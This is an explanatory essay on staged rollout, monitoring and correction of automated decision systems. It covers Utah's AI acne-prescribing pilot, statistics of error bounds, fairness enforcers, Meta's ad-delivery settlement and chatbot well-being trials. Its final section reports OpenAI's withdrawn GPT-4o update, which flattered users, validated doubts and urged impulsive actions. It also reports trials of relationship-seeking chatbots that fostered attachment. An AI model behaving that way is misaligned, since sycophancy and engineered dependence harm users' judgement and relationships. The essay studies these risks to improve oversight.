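On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs and health information, and the system chooses from approved topical treatments. Utah can let a company depart from the state's normal rules for a limited time to find out whether a new service is beneficial, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

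News reports and the state's account describe the stages differently. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | News report | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
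| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions for 500 patients, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards every week |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month, and every reported injury or disagreement |

It is also unclear whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or around the 600th, because Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that it covers about the next 500 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the attached safety protocol, so the protocol determines which version applies.

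The state's conditions are much more specific than Amsterdam's. To leave the first stage, a pilot must show at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI across hundreds of cases. It must also not have missed a single "hard stop", a rule that blocks or refers patients such as children and pregnant women. The company must report any severe injury within 24 hours, and the system then returns immediately to full physician review.

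The agreement rate is a weaker test than it may appear. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would reach 95% about three times in ten with 100 cases, and about one time in 20 with 500. Disagreements also vary in importance, from a slightly different cream to a dangerous drug. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may be inclined to accept it, so one of the two physicians could decide without seeing it.

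### What a clean record can establish

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases. If the true error rate is r and cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − r)^100

This falls to 5% when r is about 3%. A clean record therefore rules out rates above 3% with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. A useful approximation for any number of cases is

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of cases

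With 500 cases and no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.6%. If 100,000 people later used a system with that rate, about 600 of them would suffer a serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 | Chance of none in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | Almost zero |
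| 0.03% | 97% | 86% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. If they miss half, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% even when they find none in 500 cases. The upper limit is also higher for any smaller group. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin and physicians find no serious errors among them, the rate for that group could still be nearly 6%.

Hard stops get even less testing, because they matter only for the patients they are meant to exclude. If 2% of 500 patients should trigger a hard stop, the pilot tests the hard stops about ten times, and a system that passes all ten tests could still fail a quarter of the time. Developers can test hard stops more thoroughly before launch by inventing thousands of pregnant or underage patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants provide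 a version of the product for officials to try to break, and a list of the company's own test cases if the product uses generative AI. Nolla reports testing more than 10,000 cases before launch. If that many realistic cases contained no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, far lower than the first two live stages could establish. The live stages are still needed to find out whether the test cases resemble real patients, with their bad photographs and incomplete histories.

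Utah has already tightened one condition for a similar reason. An earlier pilot lets an AI system called Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. If the original 250 had been spread evenly across ten groups, a clean record could not have ruled out an error rate of up to about 11% in any one of them. With 250 in a group, that upper limit falls to 1.2%.

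### Harms that stages can miss

A stage can't reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. For example, Nolla's system can prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic. Widespread antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria, but this can take years, and a physician who reviews one sensible prescription at a time won't see it. A longer pilot helps only up to a point. A lender would have to wait three years to see every default on its first three-year loans, so it needs early signs of default and a forecast to compare them with.

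Other harms arise only at full scale. Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects 10% of applicants who would repay. While one lender tries it, those people can apply to nine others. If all ten adopt the model, the same people may be unable to borrow anywhere. A release to everyone in one town would reveal more of this effect than a release to the same number of people across a country, because the town's residents would have fewer alternatives. The town release would still miss national effects, such as a change in what most people study or buy.

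Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose a prescribing system makes serious errors in 0.2% of simple cases and 2% of complicated ones. If 5% of pilot patients have complicated cases, the overall error rate is 0.29%. If that share rises to 30% after wider release, the error rate becomes 0.74%, although the system hasn't changed. Nolla's adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, who would need their own supervised stage because the pilot includes only adults. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, despite good results in a small trial.

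### Keeping a comparison group

A comparison group helps separate the system's effects from changes in the outside world. Suppose the gap in default rates between Blue and Green borrowers widens from two points to five after a lender introduces a model. If, among similar borrowers whom loan officers still assess, the gap widens from two points to four, the model accounts for about one of the three extra points.

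Developers can detect slow harms by keeping a small group on the old process after the limited release has succeeded, when many developers would end the comparison. If 5,000 out of 100,000 people stay with the old process, and 10% of them have a bad outcome, the comparison with everyone else has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 people, it would be about 1.9 points. The same people have to stay in the group, because swapping them every few months would hide effects that build up over time. The old process must also keep working the same way. If loan officers start copying the model, or applicants rejected in one group compete with the other group for loans, the difference between the groups will understate the model's effect.

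The ethical objection is that a lasting comparison group denies some people a better service. If a medical model lowers the rate of complications from 10% to 9%, keeping 5,000 patients a year on the old process causes about 50 extra complications annually. As with randomised treatment, keeping a comparison group is easier to defend while doctors are unsure of the benefit. A hospital could set a date for ending the comparison, and end it earlier if the results strongly favoured either side. It could instead introduce the model to wards in random order. Every ward would eventually get it, but the comparison would end when the last one did, so the hospital would learn less about slow harms.

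In Amsterdam, nobody knew whether the model or the caseworkers treated people more fairly, so leaving one group's cases to caseworkers would not obviously have put its members at a disadvantage. The objection is weakest when there is this kind of uncertainty, which is also when the comparison is most useful.

### Delay, consent and premature release

Staging delays the benefits of a good system. Amsterdam had projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. If the forecast had been right, the city would have lost those benefits for each year it spent testing. The pilot suggested the forecast was wrong, but the city couldn't have known this in advance.

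Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Suppose a medical tool has a 90% chance of preventing 100 complications a year and a 10% chance of causing 1,000 a year, and that six months of either a small pilot or a full release would show which it does. Compared with a full release, the pilot would on average fail to prevent 45 complications but avoid causing 50. If the chance of harm were 5%, immediate release would do better. The case for staging is stronger when the harm is hard to reverse or takes a long time to notice.

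Staging can also allow an earlier release. Ruling out a serious error rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious error, and no company could collect that many from real patients before it starts treating them. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, has said he wants to let innovators proceed "without waiting years and years" for government, while still protecting the public (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

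A second objection is that pilots experiment on people. An immediate full release does so too, on more people and with less chance to learn, but this doesn't answer the complaint about consent. Acne patients in Utah choose to sign up and can ask for a human physician at any time. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam needed the money and had no comparable choice. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which discusses Smart Check, reports that even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in such systems. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design. Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council and dropped some variables at its request, but went ahead after the council rejected the whole project. When people can't refuse, a city can at least test silently as much as possible and make sure that a flag during the pilot can't delay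 anyone's payments.

The third objection is that a pilot can make a premature release look responsible. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the head of Utah's medical licensing board and his colleagues learned about the Doctronic pilot from the news. In March 2026, 11 board members asked the state to halt it, citing the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The immediate danger was limited because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to fully automate the process soon. The state has since worked with board members on new proposals, including Nolla's.

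A limited permission can also look like a general endorsement. The agreement with Nolla is explicitly not an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI, but the headline *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) could easily suggest otherwise. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs federal permission, since a state can waive only its own rules.

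Publishing a pilot's conditions beforehand and its results afterwards makes this kind of cover harder to maintain. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes its agreements and has outside organisations check the developers' claims against decision records. These checks matter because Nolla's most prominent figure, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, comes from the company itself. By that figure, clinicians disagreed with up to 4% of the recommendations, and the state would need to know how many of those could have hurt someone.

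## Choosing and timing a correction

An alarm shows that something is probably wrong, but not what caused it or how to fix it. The usual order of response is to confirm the alarm, find the cause, limit the damage, correct the problem and check that the correction worked. If the possible harm is severe, limiting the damage should come first, since a false alarm then causes only a short interruption.

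Suppose a lender's monitor raises an alarm because the gap in approval rates between Blue and Green applicants has widened from two percentage points to eight. The lender measures the gap again on new applications and gets six. Such drops are common because a monitor is most likely to raise an alarm when chance has exaggerated a gap. Loan officers still assess a comparison group, where the gap hasn't changed, so the cause is probably in the model or its data. Staff discover that a credit agency has stopped sending rent records for some districts where many Green applicants live. While they fix this, loan officers review every rejection from those districts. The lender then restores the records and reassesses everyone it rejected in the meantime. To check the result with a margin of error of two points, it needs about 5,000 new applicants in each group. With 1,000, the margin would be 4.4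 points, too wide to reliably distinguish a gap of six from a gap of two.

A different cause would have needed a different correction. The main options are below.

| Correction | Speed | Can the developer undo it? | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | Minutes | Yes | People wait, or go back to the old process |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours, if someone kept it | Yes | The old faults return, and the population may have changed since |
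| Change thresholds | Hours | Yes, for future decisions | Errors may move from one group to another |
| Override single decisions | Immediate | Yes, for future decisions | Similar people may get different decisions |
| Change the data and retrain | Weeks or months | Yes, if the old version still exists | The new model may learn new errors |
| Help the people harmed | Weeks to years | Rarely | It is expensive, and some people are hard to find |
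| Abandon the system | Days to months | With difficulty | Its benefits end, and the alternative may be worse |

The fast options mostly limit further harm while a fuller correction is prepared. Pausing a lending model doesn't restore the credit scores of people who have already defaulted, and lowering a threshold doesn't bring back applicants who have given up. The filter that discards some of the incidents police find on patrol changes the data without retraining, but it also leaves earlier records unchanged.

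### The cost of waiting

Cano and colleagues prove a simple result about averages that shows why delay is expensive. Count each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0. When decision number t arrives, the acceptance rate since launch changes by

(new decision − old rate) / t

The numerator of this fraction is always between −1 and 1, so one decision can move the rate by at most 1/t. Suppose a system has accepted 60% of applicants and should have accepted no more than 55%.

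| Decisions so far | Rejections in a row needed to reach 55% | Decisions needed at a 50% acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 910 | 10,000 |

If the lender waits ten times as long to start a correction, the correction takes ten times as long. A sensible lender would not reject 910 people in a row to fix an average, so it would use the slower correction in the last column. It should also judge the correction by recent decisions, not by the rate since launch.

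Feedback increases the harm caused by delaying a correction. In the speech recogniser example, the gap between Northern and Southern users was about 1,300 in month 20 and 6,500 in month 40. If the company switched to worst-case training in month 20, the gap would fall below 200 in about eight months. If it waited until month 40, reaching that level would take 14 months, and thousands more Southern users would have left by then.

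### Overriding decisions one at a time

An enforcer, also called a shield, is a component that overrides some of a system's decisions to keep a chosen measure within limits. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works backwards from a deadline. Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups must differ by at most 10 percentage points after 100 applicants. Each override carries a penalty, and finishing outside the limit carries an infinite one. For every possible combination of applicant and approval counts in the two groups, a program calculates the expected penalty from the overrides still needed to finish within the limit. When an applicant arrives, the enforcer compares the expected penalty for keeping the lender's decision with the expected penalty for reversing it, and chooses the option with the lower penalty.

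The limit then holds at the deadline in every run, even if the lender's estimate of who will apply is wrong. A wrong estimate only causes unnecessary overrides. In tests on standard datasets, models without an enforcer broke their demographic parity limit in 44% of cases and their equal opportunity limit in 65%, while models with an enforcer never broke either limit.

With a 10-point limit on the gap between men and women in German credit data, the loss of accuracy was below 1.5% for demographic parity but above 50% for equal opportunity. A likely reason is that the enforcer gets data on whether an applicant would have repaid only after each decision. To guarantee equal approval rates among those who would have repaid, it may have to accept or reject almost everyone. Real lenders never learn what rejected applicants would have done, so they couldn't run the equal opportunity version.

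Enforcers of this kind can also be abrupt, doing nothing for a long time and then overriding one decision after another. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose overriding decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average drifts. Suppose two companies bid the same amount for advertising space, so each should get half of it, but the platform's model picks company A 65% of the time. One of their rules overrides a choice of A with probability

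4 × (A's share so far − 0.5)²

whenever A's share is above a half. This is 4% when A has had 60% of the space and 16% when it has had 70%. A's share would settle at about 61.5%, where the model's preference for A and the overrides balance. A steeper rule would bring it closer to 50% but never all the way, because the overrides stop when A's share reaches a half. To settle at 50%, the enforcer would have to start at a lower share, such as 40%, and override about 23% of the choices of A by the time A had half the space. That would mean overriding 15 of every 100 decisions for as long as the model ran. If an enforcer still has this much to do after a few months, the developer should fix the model.

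The researchers compared this method with two earlier enforcers on runs of 500 people.

| Enforcer | Average overrides | Average final gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random overrides | 25 | 2.6 points |
| Earlier method, same plan reused every 50 people | 24 | 3.6 points |
| Earlier method, new plan every 50 people | 6 | 7.2 points |

The last method needed far fewer overrides because it only had to stay below 15 points, while the random overrides had a target of 7.5. When the model's own acceptance rates change unpredictably, the guarantee for random overrides is weaker. A steep enough rule can keep the average inside a range in the long run, but can't bring it to an exact target.

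### Who pays for a better average

The strongest objection to enforcers is that they treat some people unfairly to correct a statistic. Two applicants with identical records can get different decisions because one applied when the average had drifted. The people who benefit are usually not the people the system wronged. If a lender wrongly rejects 100 Green applicants in spring, approving 100 extra Green applicants in autumn will correct the average, but the spring applicants will still have no loans.

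One reply is that the original decisions were not perfectly fair to individuals either. Many applicants fall close to the cut-off, where small errors in a score decide the result. An enforcer does less damage if it reverses only these borderline decisions. The 2024 design can set a higher penalty for reversing a confident decision, although the experiments used the same penalty for every override. A lender could also permit overrides only from rejection to approval, so that nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have got. Even then, an extra loan can hurt someone who is likely to default.

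Cano and colleagues mention a steadier alternative, adjusting each group's acceptance threshold. Two Green applicants with the same score would then get the same decision, but a Blue applicant with that score might get a different one. Separate thresholds may also be illegal in lending. An enforcer is easiest to defend when each decision matters little to the person affected, as with one advertisement among hundreds. For loans or medical care, it is better to treat the need for overrides as a reason to review cases and reopen those of people the system has already wronged.

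### Correction as continuous control

A correction can run continuously instead of waiting for an alarm, as a thermostat does when it keeps measuring the temperature and adjusting the heat. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies this idea to platforms that recommend videos, articles or products. These platforms have an exposure loop, in which items that get early attention rank higher, which brings them more attention and raises their rank further. Creators who get too little attention may stop producing, leaving users with less choice.

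De Pasquale and colleagues describe two controllers that work at different speeds. The fast one acts every time the platform ranks items. It gives a boost to any group of items that is behind its target for exposure:

adjusted score = relevance + gain × shortfall

Suppose a platform wants a group of creators to get 1,000 views over a day. After six hours they should have 250, but they have 200, so the shortfall is 50. With a gain of 0.002, each of their items gets a boost of 0.1. Once they are back on schedule, the boost disappears. Because the target covers the whole day, the platform can provide most of the exposure when suitable users are online, which reduces relevance less than meeting a quota on every page would.

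The slow controller sets the target over weeks or months, based on how users and creators respond. This is the harder job, as a small example shows. A platform has 210 users in three groups and recommends one of three creators to each user.

| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Relevance to group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
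| Relevance to group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If everyone gets the most relevant creator, Creator 2 gets only the ten users in group 3, or 4.8% of recommendations. Creators in this model tend to leave if they get less than about 10%, so Creator 2 almost certainly leaves, and group 3 then gets Creator 1, who is less relevant to them. The platform could prevent this by guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of exposure, or a share in proportion to the creator's relevance, which De Pasquale and colleagues call minimum opportunity. The next table shows how much is lost under each guarantee when it is set just high enough to give Creator 2 15% of recommendations.

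| Rule | Creator 3's share | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant creator for everyone, before Creator 2 leaves | 0% | 189 |
| The same rule, after Creator 2 leaves | 0% | 182 |
| Minimum exposure | 15% | 150 |
| Minimum opportunity | 0.3% | 178 |

Minimum exposure loses a lot of relevance because the platform also has to promote Creator 3, whom hardly anyone wants. Minimum opportunity avoids most of this loss, but it still leaves total relevance slightly lower than if the platform had let Creator 2 leave. It raises average relevance for group 3 from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers it for group 2 from 0.9 to 0.79. Fairness here helps a small group and makes recommendations modestly worse for a large one, although De Pasquale and colleagues argue that it can improve a platform's overall performance over time. A slow controller that maximised total relevance would let Creator 2 leave, so someone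 has to decide how much group 3's experience counts.

The choice between guarantees also depends on facts the example leaves out. Minimum exposure might be worth its drawbacks if Creator 3 were the only source of a political viewpoint, or if Creator 3 would improve with an audience. The researchers deliberately kept their simulations simple, and they say that validated models of how users and creators respond are scarce.

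### Learning by trial which policy works

Without such a model, a program can try to learn the response during use. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) treats a decision rule and the population it affects as one system, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well over many rounds. The policy can allow a loss now, such as less accurate decisions, if this moves the population towards a state where the groups are more equal and later decisions are better. Retraining a model each round on the latest data does not optimize for these later gains.

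The researchers prove limits that hold with high probability on the total loss and on how much in total the policy violates its fairness requirement while it learns. They compared their method with repeated retraining in simulations that combined real datasets with invented rules for how people respond. The policies that accepted short-term losses could lead to better long-run states.

A limit on total violations still allows some violations, and these affect people. To find out whether a lower cut-off would help Green borrowers, a lender has to lend to some of them who will default. A program that learns from scratch may also try policies that any loan officer would know are bad. Starting from past data worked much better in Rateike and colleagues' simulations.

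A lender can reduce the harm by testing only small changes to a rule that already works, and by setting a maximum loss for each group in advance. It could also bear the harm from its experiments itself, for instance by not reporting defaults on trial loans to credit agencies. These precautions slow down learning, and they may not be enough to justify this kind of experiment for decisions such as bail or cancer treatment, where one bad experimental decision can ruin a life.

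### How Meta adjusts the audience for housing advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used continuous correction on a very large scale. When a landlord places an advertisement, Meta predicts which users will find it relevant and shows it mainly to them. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that this process was discriminatory and broke the Fair Housing Act. Even if a landlord chose a balanced audience, the people who saw the advertisement could differ from that audience in sex and race.

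The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum the Act then allowed. It stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a new system to reduce disparities in delivery. Meta announced that it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover.

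For each advertisement, the Variance Reduction System compares the eligible users whom the advertiser targeted with the users who have seen the advertisement so far. "Variance" here means the difference between these two audiences. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 42% of the views, the variance for sex is 8%. The system re-ranks advertisements to bring the two audiences closer together (Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads*). Meta doesn't store users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and places of residence. It also adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

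In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets that became stricter in stages during the year. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The figures below, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), cover housing advertisements with at least 300 views between May and August 2024.

| Measure | Target share of advertisements | Result |
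|---|---|---|
| Variance for sex at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Variance for sex at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Variance for estimated race at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Variance for estimated race at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, and the results were improving. Guidehouse found that 41.2% of advertisements were outside the 5% limit for race in the last four months of 2023, but the share was still 36% in the later period. All violations also count equally toward the targets, whether an advertisement's variance is 11% or 60%.

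Guidehouse's independence had limits. Meta proposed the firm, and the government consented. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got identical percentages, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It had no access to individual records from the reporting period, so it created artificial data to test the earlier steps. The tests showed that the results depended on how certain an estimate of race had to be before it counted. Guidehouse considered Meta's choice of 50% reasonable and said this did not affect its verdict.

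In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, outside researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving anyone better access to housing. Suppose 60 men and 40 women from a balanced audience each see an advertisement once. Meta could equalise the views by showing it to 20 fewer men, or by showing it again to 20 of the same women. Neither change would reach any more women. The researchers also say the terms would have allowed Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers.

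In tests with real advertisements, the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers also tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which showed that fairness did not require the extra expense. Better targets would have included the number of people reached in each group as well as the gap between groups.

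The agreement provided for court oversight and regular reviews until June 27, 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies after that date, but the agreement no longer requires Meta to meet these targets or let an outside firm check them. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last covering the period to August 2024. It does not show whether Meta kept the system running after the obligation ended. If Meta switched it off, the old disparities could return, because the system adjusts delivery to counter underlying predictions that still skew it.

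### When retraining makes a model worse

Retraining a model that has become less accurate can do harm if the model has already changed the outcomes it predicts. When its predictions lead to successful treatment, high-risk patients look safe in the records. If treated patients with a certain warning sign die no more often than patients without it, a model retrained on those records will learn that the sign does not predict death. It will then rely on weaker signs and flag more people who were never in danger.

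Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the treatment worked. They required each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the outcome, and measured its specificity, the share of other patients it did not flag.

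| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a model that predicts death, once | Its specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| Hospital builds that model while already using one that predicts kidney injury | Its specificity is 8% to 15% lower |
| Hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If specificity fell from 70% to 50%, for example, false alarms per 1,000 patients not at risk would rise from 300 to 500. The second and third situations are easy to overlook because the team responsible for one model may not know how another team's model has affected its data. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation, and recommend that hospitals record when a model has influenced care.

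A retrained model can also look better while patients do worse (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*). Suppose half of the patients with a fast-growing tumour survive a year with treatment and 20% survive without it. A model correctly predicts that they will do worse than other patients, so doctors decide treatment isn't worthwhile. Survival falls to 20%, and the model now separates these patients from the rest more clearly. Retraining on the new records would make it predict even lower survival for them, and an audit of its accuracy would show an improvement.

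Before retraining, a hospital needs to know which patients the old model flagged, what treatment they received, and how similar patients fared without the model's influence. If it lacks these records, it is often safer to keep or pause the old model while collecting them. The new version should also run silently beside the old one before it guides care.

### Abandoning a system

Abandoning a system is the right correction when a simpler process does the job better, or when repeated repairs fail to keep the harm within its limit. It can also be right when an accurate system serves a purpose that the people affected have good reason to reject. The decision gets harder with time. Amsterdam could end Smart Check after three months because its caseworkers were still there to screen applications. A city that had dismissed its caseworkers five years earlier would have had to choose between a faulty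 model and no screening.

A system's effects continue after it is shut down. If a police department drops its forecasting software but keeps planning patrols from the records the software helped to create, officers will keep visiting the same areas. People who stopped applying to a lender won't hear that it has changed its system, so someone has to contact them. This is a reason to work out before launch who can run the old process, how long they would need to restart it, and which records would identify the people owed a new decision. If a lender deletes every record when it shuts down a model, it can no longer find those people.

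## Watching conversational systems and AI agents for cumulative effects

A chatbot's replies are harder to judge one at a time than a lender's decisions, which can be counted as approvals or rejections. A single reply that praises a user's plan is usually harmless, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to it. But if the user gets the same encouragement every day for three months and stops asking friends for advice, the harm is in how the user's habits have changed. Harm can also build up among AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. One agent's shortcut may do no damage until other agents read its work and copy it.

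The unit of measurement then has to be larger than a single output.

| Where the harm builds up | Unit | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A user's habits or beliefs | One person over weeks or months | Loneliness, time spent with other people, judgements made without the AI |
| A long conversation | The whole conversation | How the model answers a question late on, compared with its answer in a new conversation |
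| A group of agents | One network | The share of agents that break a rule in each round |

Measuring effects per person instead of per message leaves less data. A company with 300,000 messages from 1,000 people has only 1,000 cases for judging whether its users have become lonelier, and it has to wait weeks for each one.

### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

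In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

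The tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began rolling back fully to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could react this fast because the flattery was obvious within a conversation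 or two, whereas a milder version might have drawn few complaints.

A short trial can favour a sycophantic model. Suppose five conversations in every 100 involve a bad plan. The old model criticises the plan and gets a thumbs-up 40% of the time, while the new one praises it and gets 90%. Both get 80% in the other 95 conversations. Overall approval rises from 78% to 80.5%, so the new model wins the trial, and the users who followed bad plans find out months later that the plans were bad. Because the trial and the reward signal both rely on approval, the trial also can't catch a mistake that the reward signal introduced. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, yet increased their trust in the AI and their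 preference for it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. These changes should catch another obvious case of sycophancy. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a rating of one reply, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may still be satisfied with it.

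### What month-long trials can detect

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

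That last result is weak evidence that heavy use causes harm, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and loneliness may lead people to chat more. The lack of significant effects also does not rule out small ones. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, though adjusting for people's starting scores would make smaller differences detectable.

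A larger trial distinguished people's enjoyment of a chatbot from their attachment to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship, for instance by expressing emotions and claiming personal experiences, and to make others cold and formal.

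In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the advantage had fallen to four points. A one-session test would therefore have exaggerated the lasting appeal almost threefold. People's sadness when conversations ended was about six points higher with these versions, and it increased over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern.

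Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. This is precise for a one-month trial, but the trial could still have missed a loss of 0.04 standard deviations, which would add up to almost half a standard deviation in a year if it recurred every month.

Both trials mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another. If all chatbots make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends, such comparisons won't reveal it. Several trials reported in 2026 used other comparisons.

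- Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days. They found the conversations pleasant but reported greater loneliness.
- In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely.
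- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games. The word games were more habit-forming.
- *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) took the opposite approach and paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely and saw more of other people.

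Only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the last result fits the idea that chatbots displace human contact even when people use them for practical tasks. However, the participants knew they were giving up AI, and the trial included only people willing to do so for $40 a week. The findings are also mixed, since PsyPost reports a study in which the companion chatbot Replika eased loneliness.

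None of the four trials in the list ran longer than a month, so even a clear effect might later level off, fade or grow. A company could test this by giving people access to a new feature on randomly chosen dates, then comparing, on a single day, those who have had it for one, three and six months.

### What surveys can add

Longer studies have mostly been observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Early heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavier users at the second survey tended to spend less time with people and have lower well-being. The estimated effects were small. Early use that was one standard deviation higher predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower, through its link to continued use. The 63%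 who dropped out may have had different experiences, and the second survey measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first.

Surveying the same people several times can give better evidence of whether isolation precedes heavier chatbot use or follows it. In one such study that PsyPost describes, people who felt isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. If both relationships are causal, they form a feedback loop.

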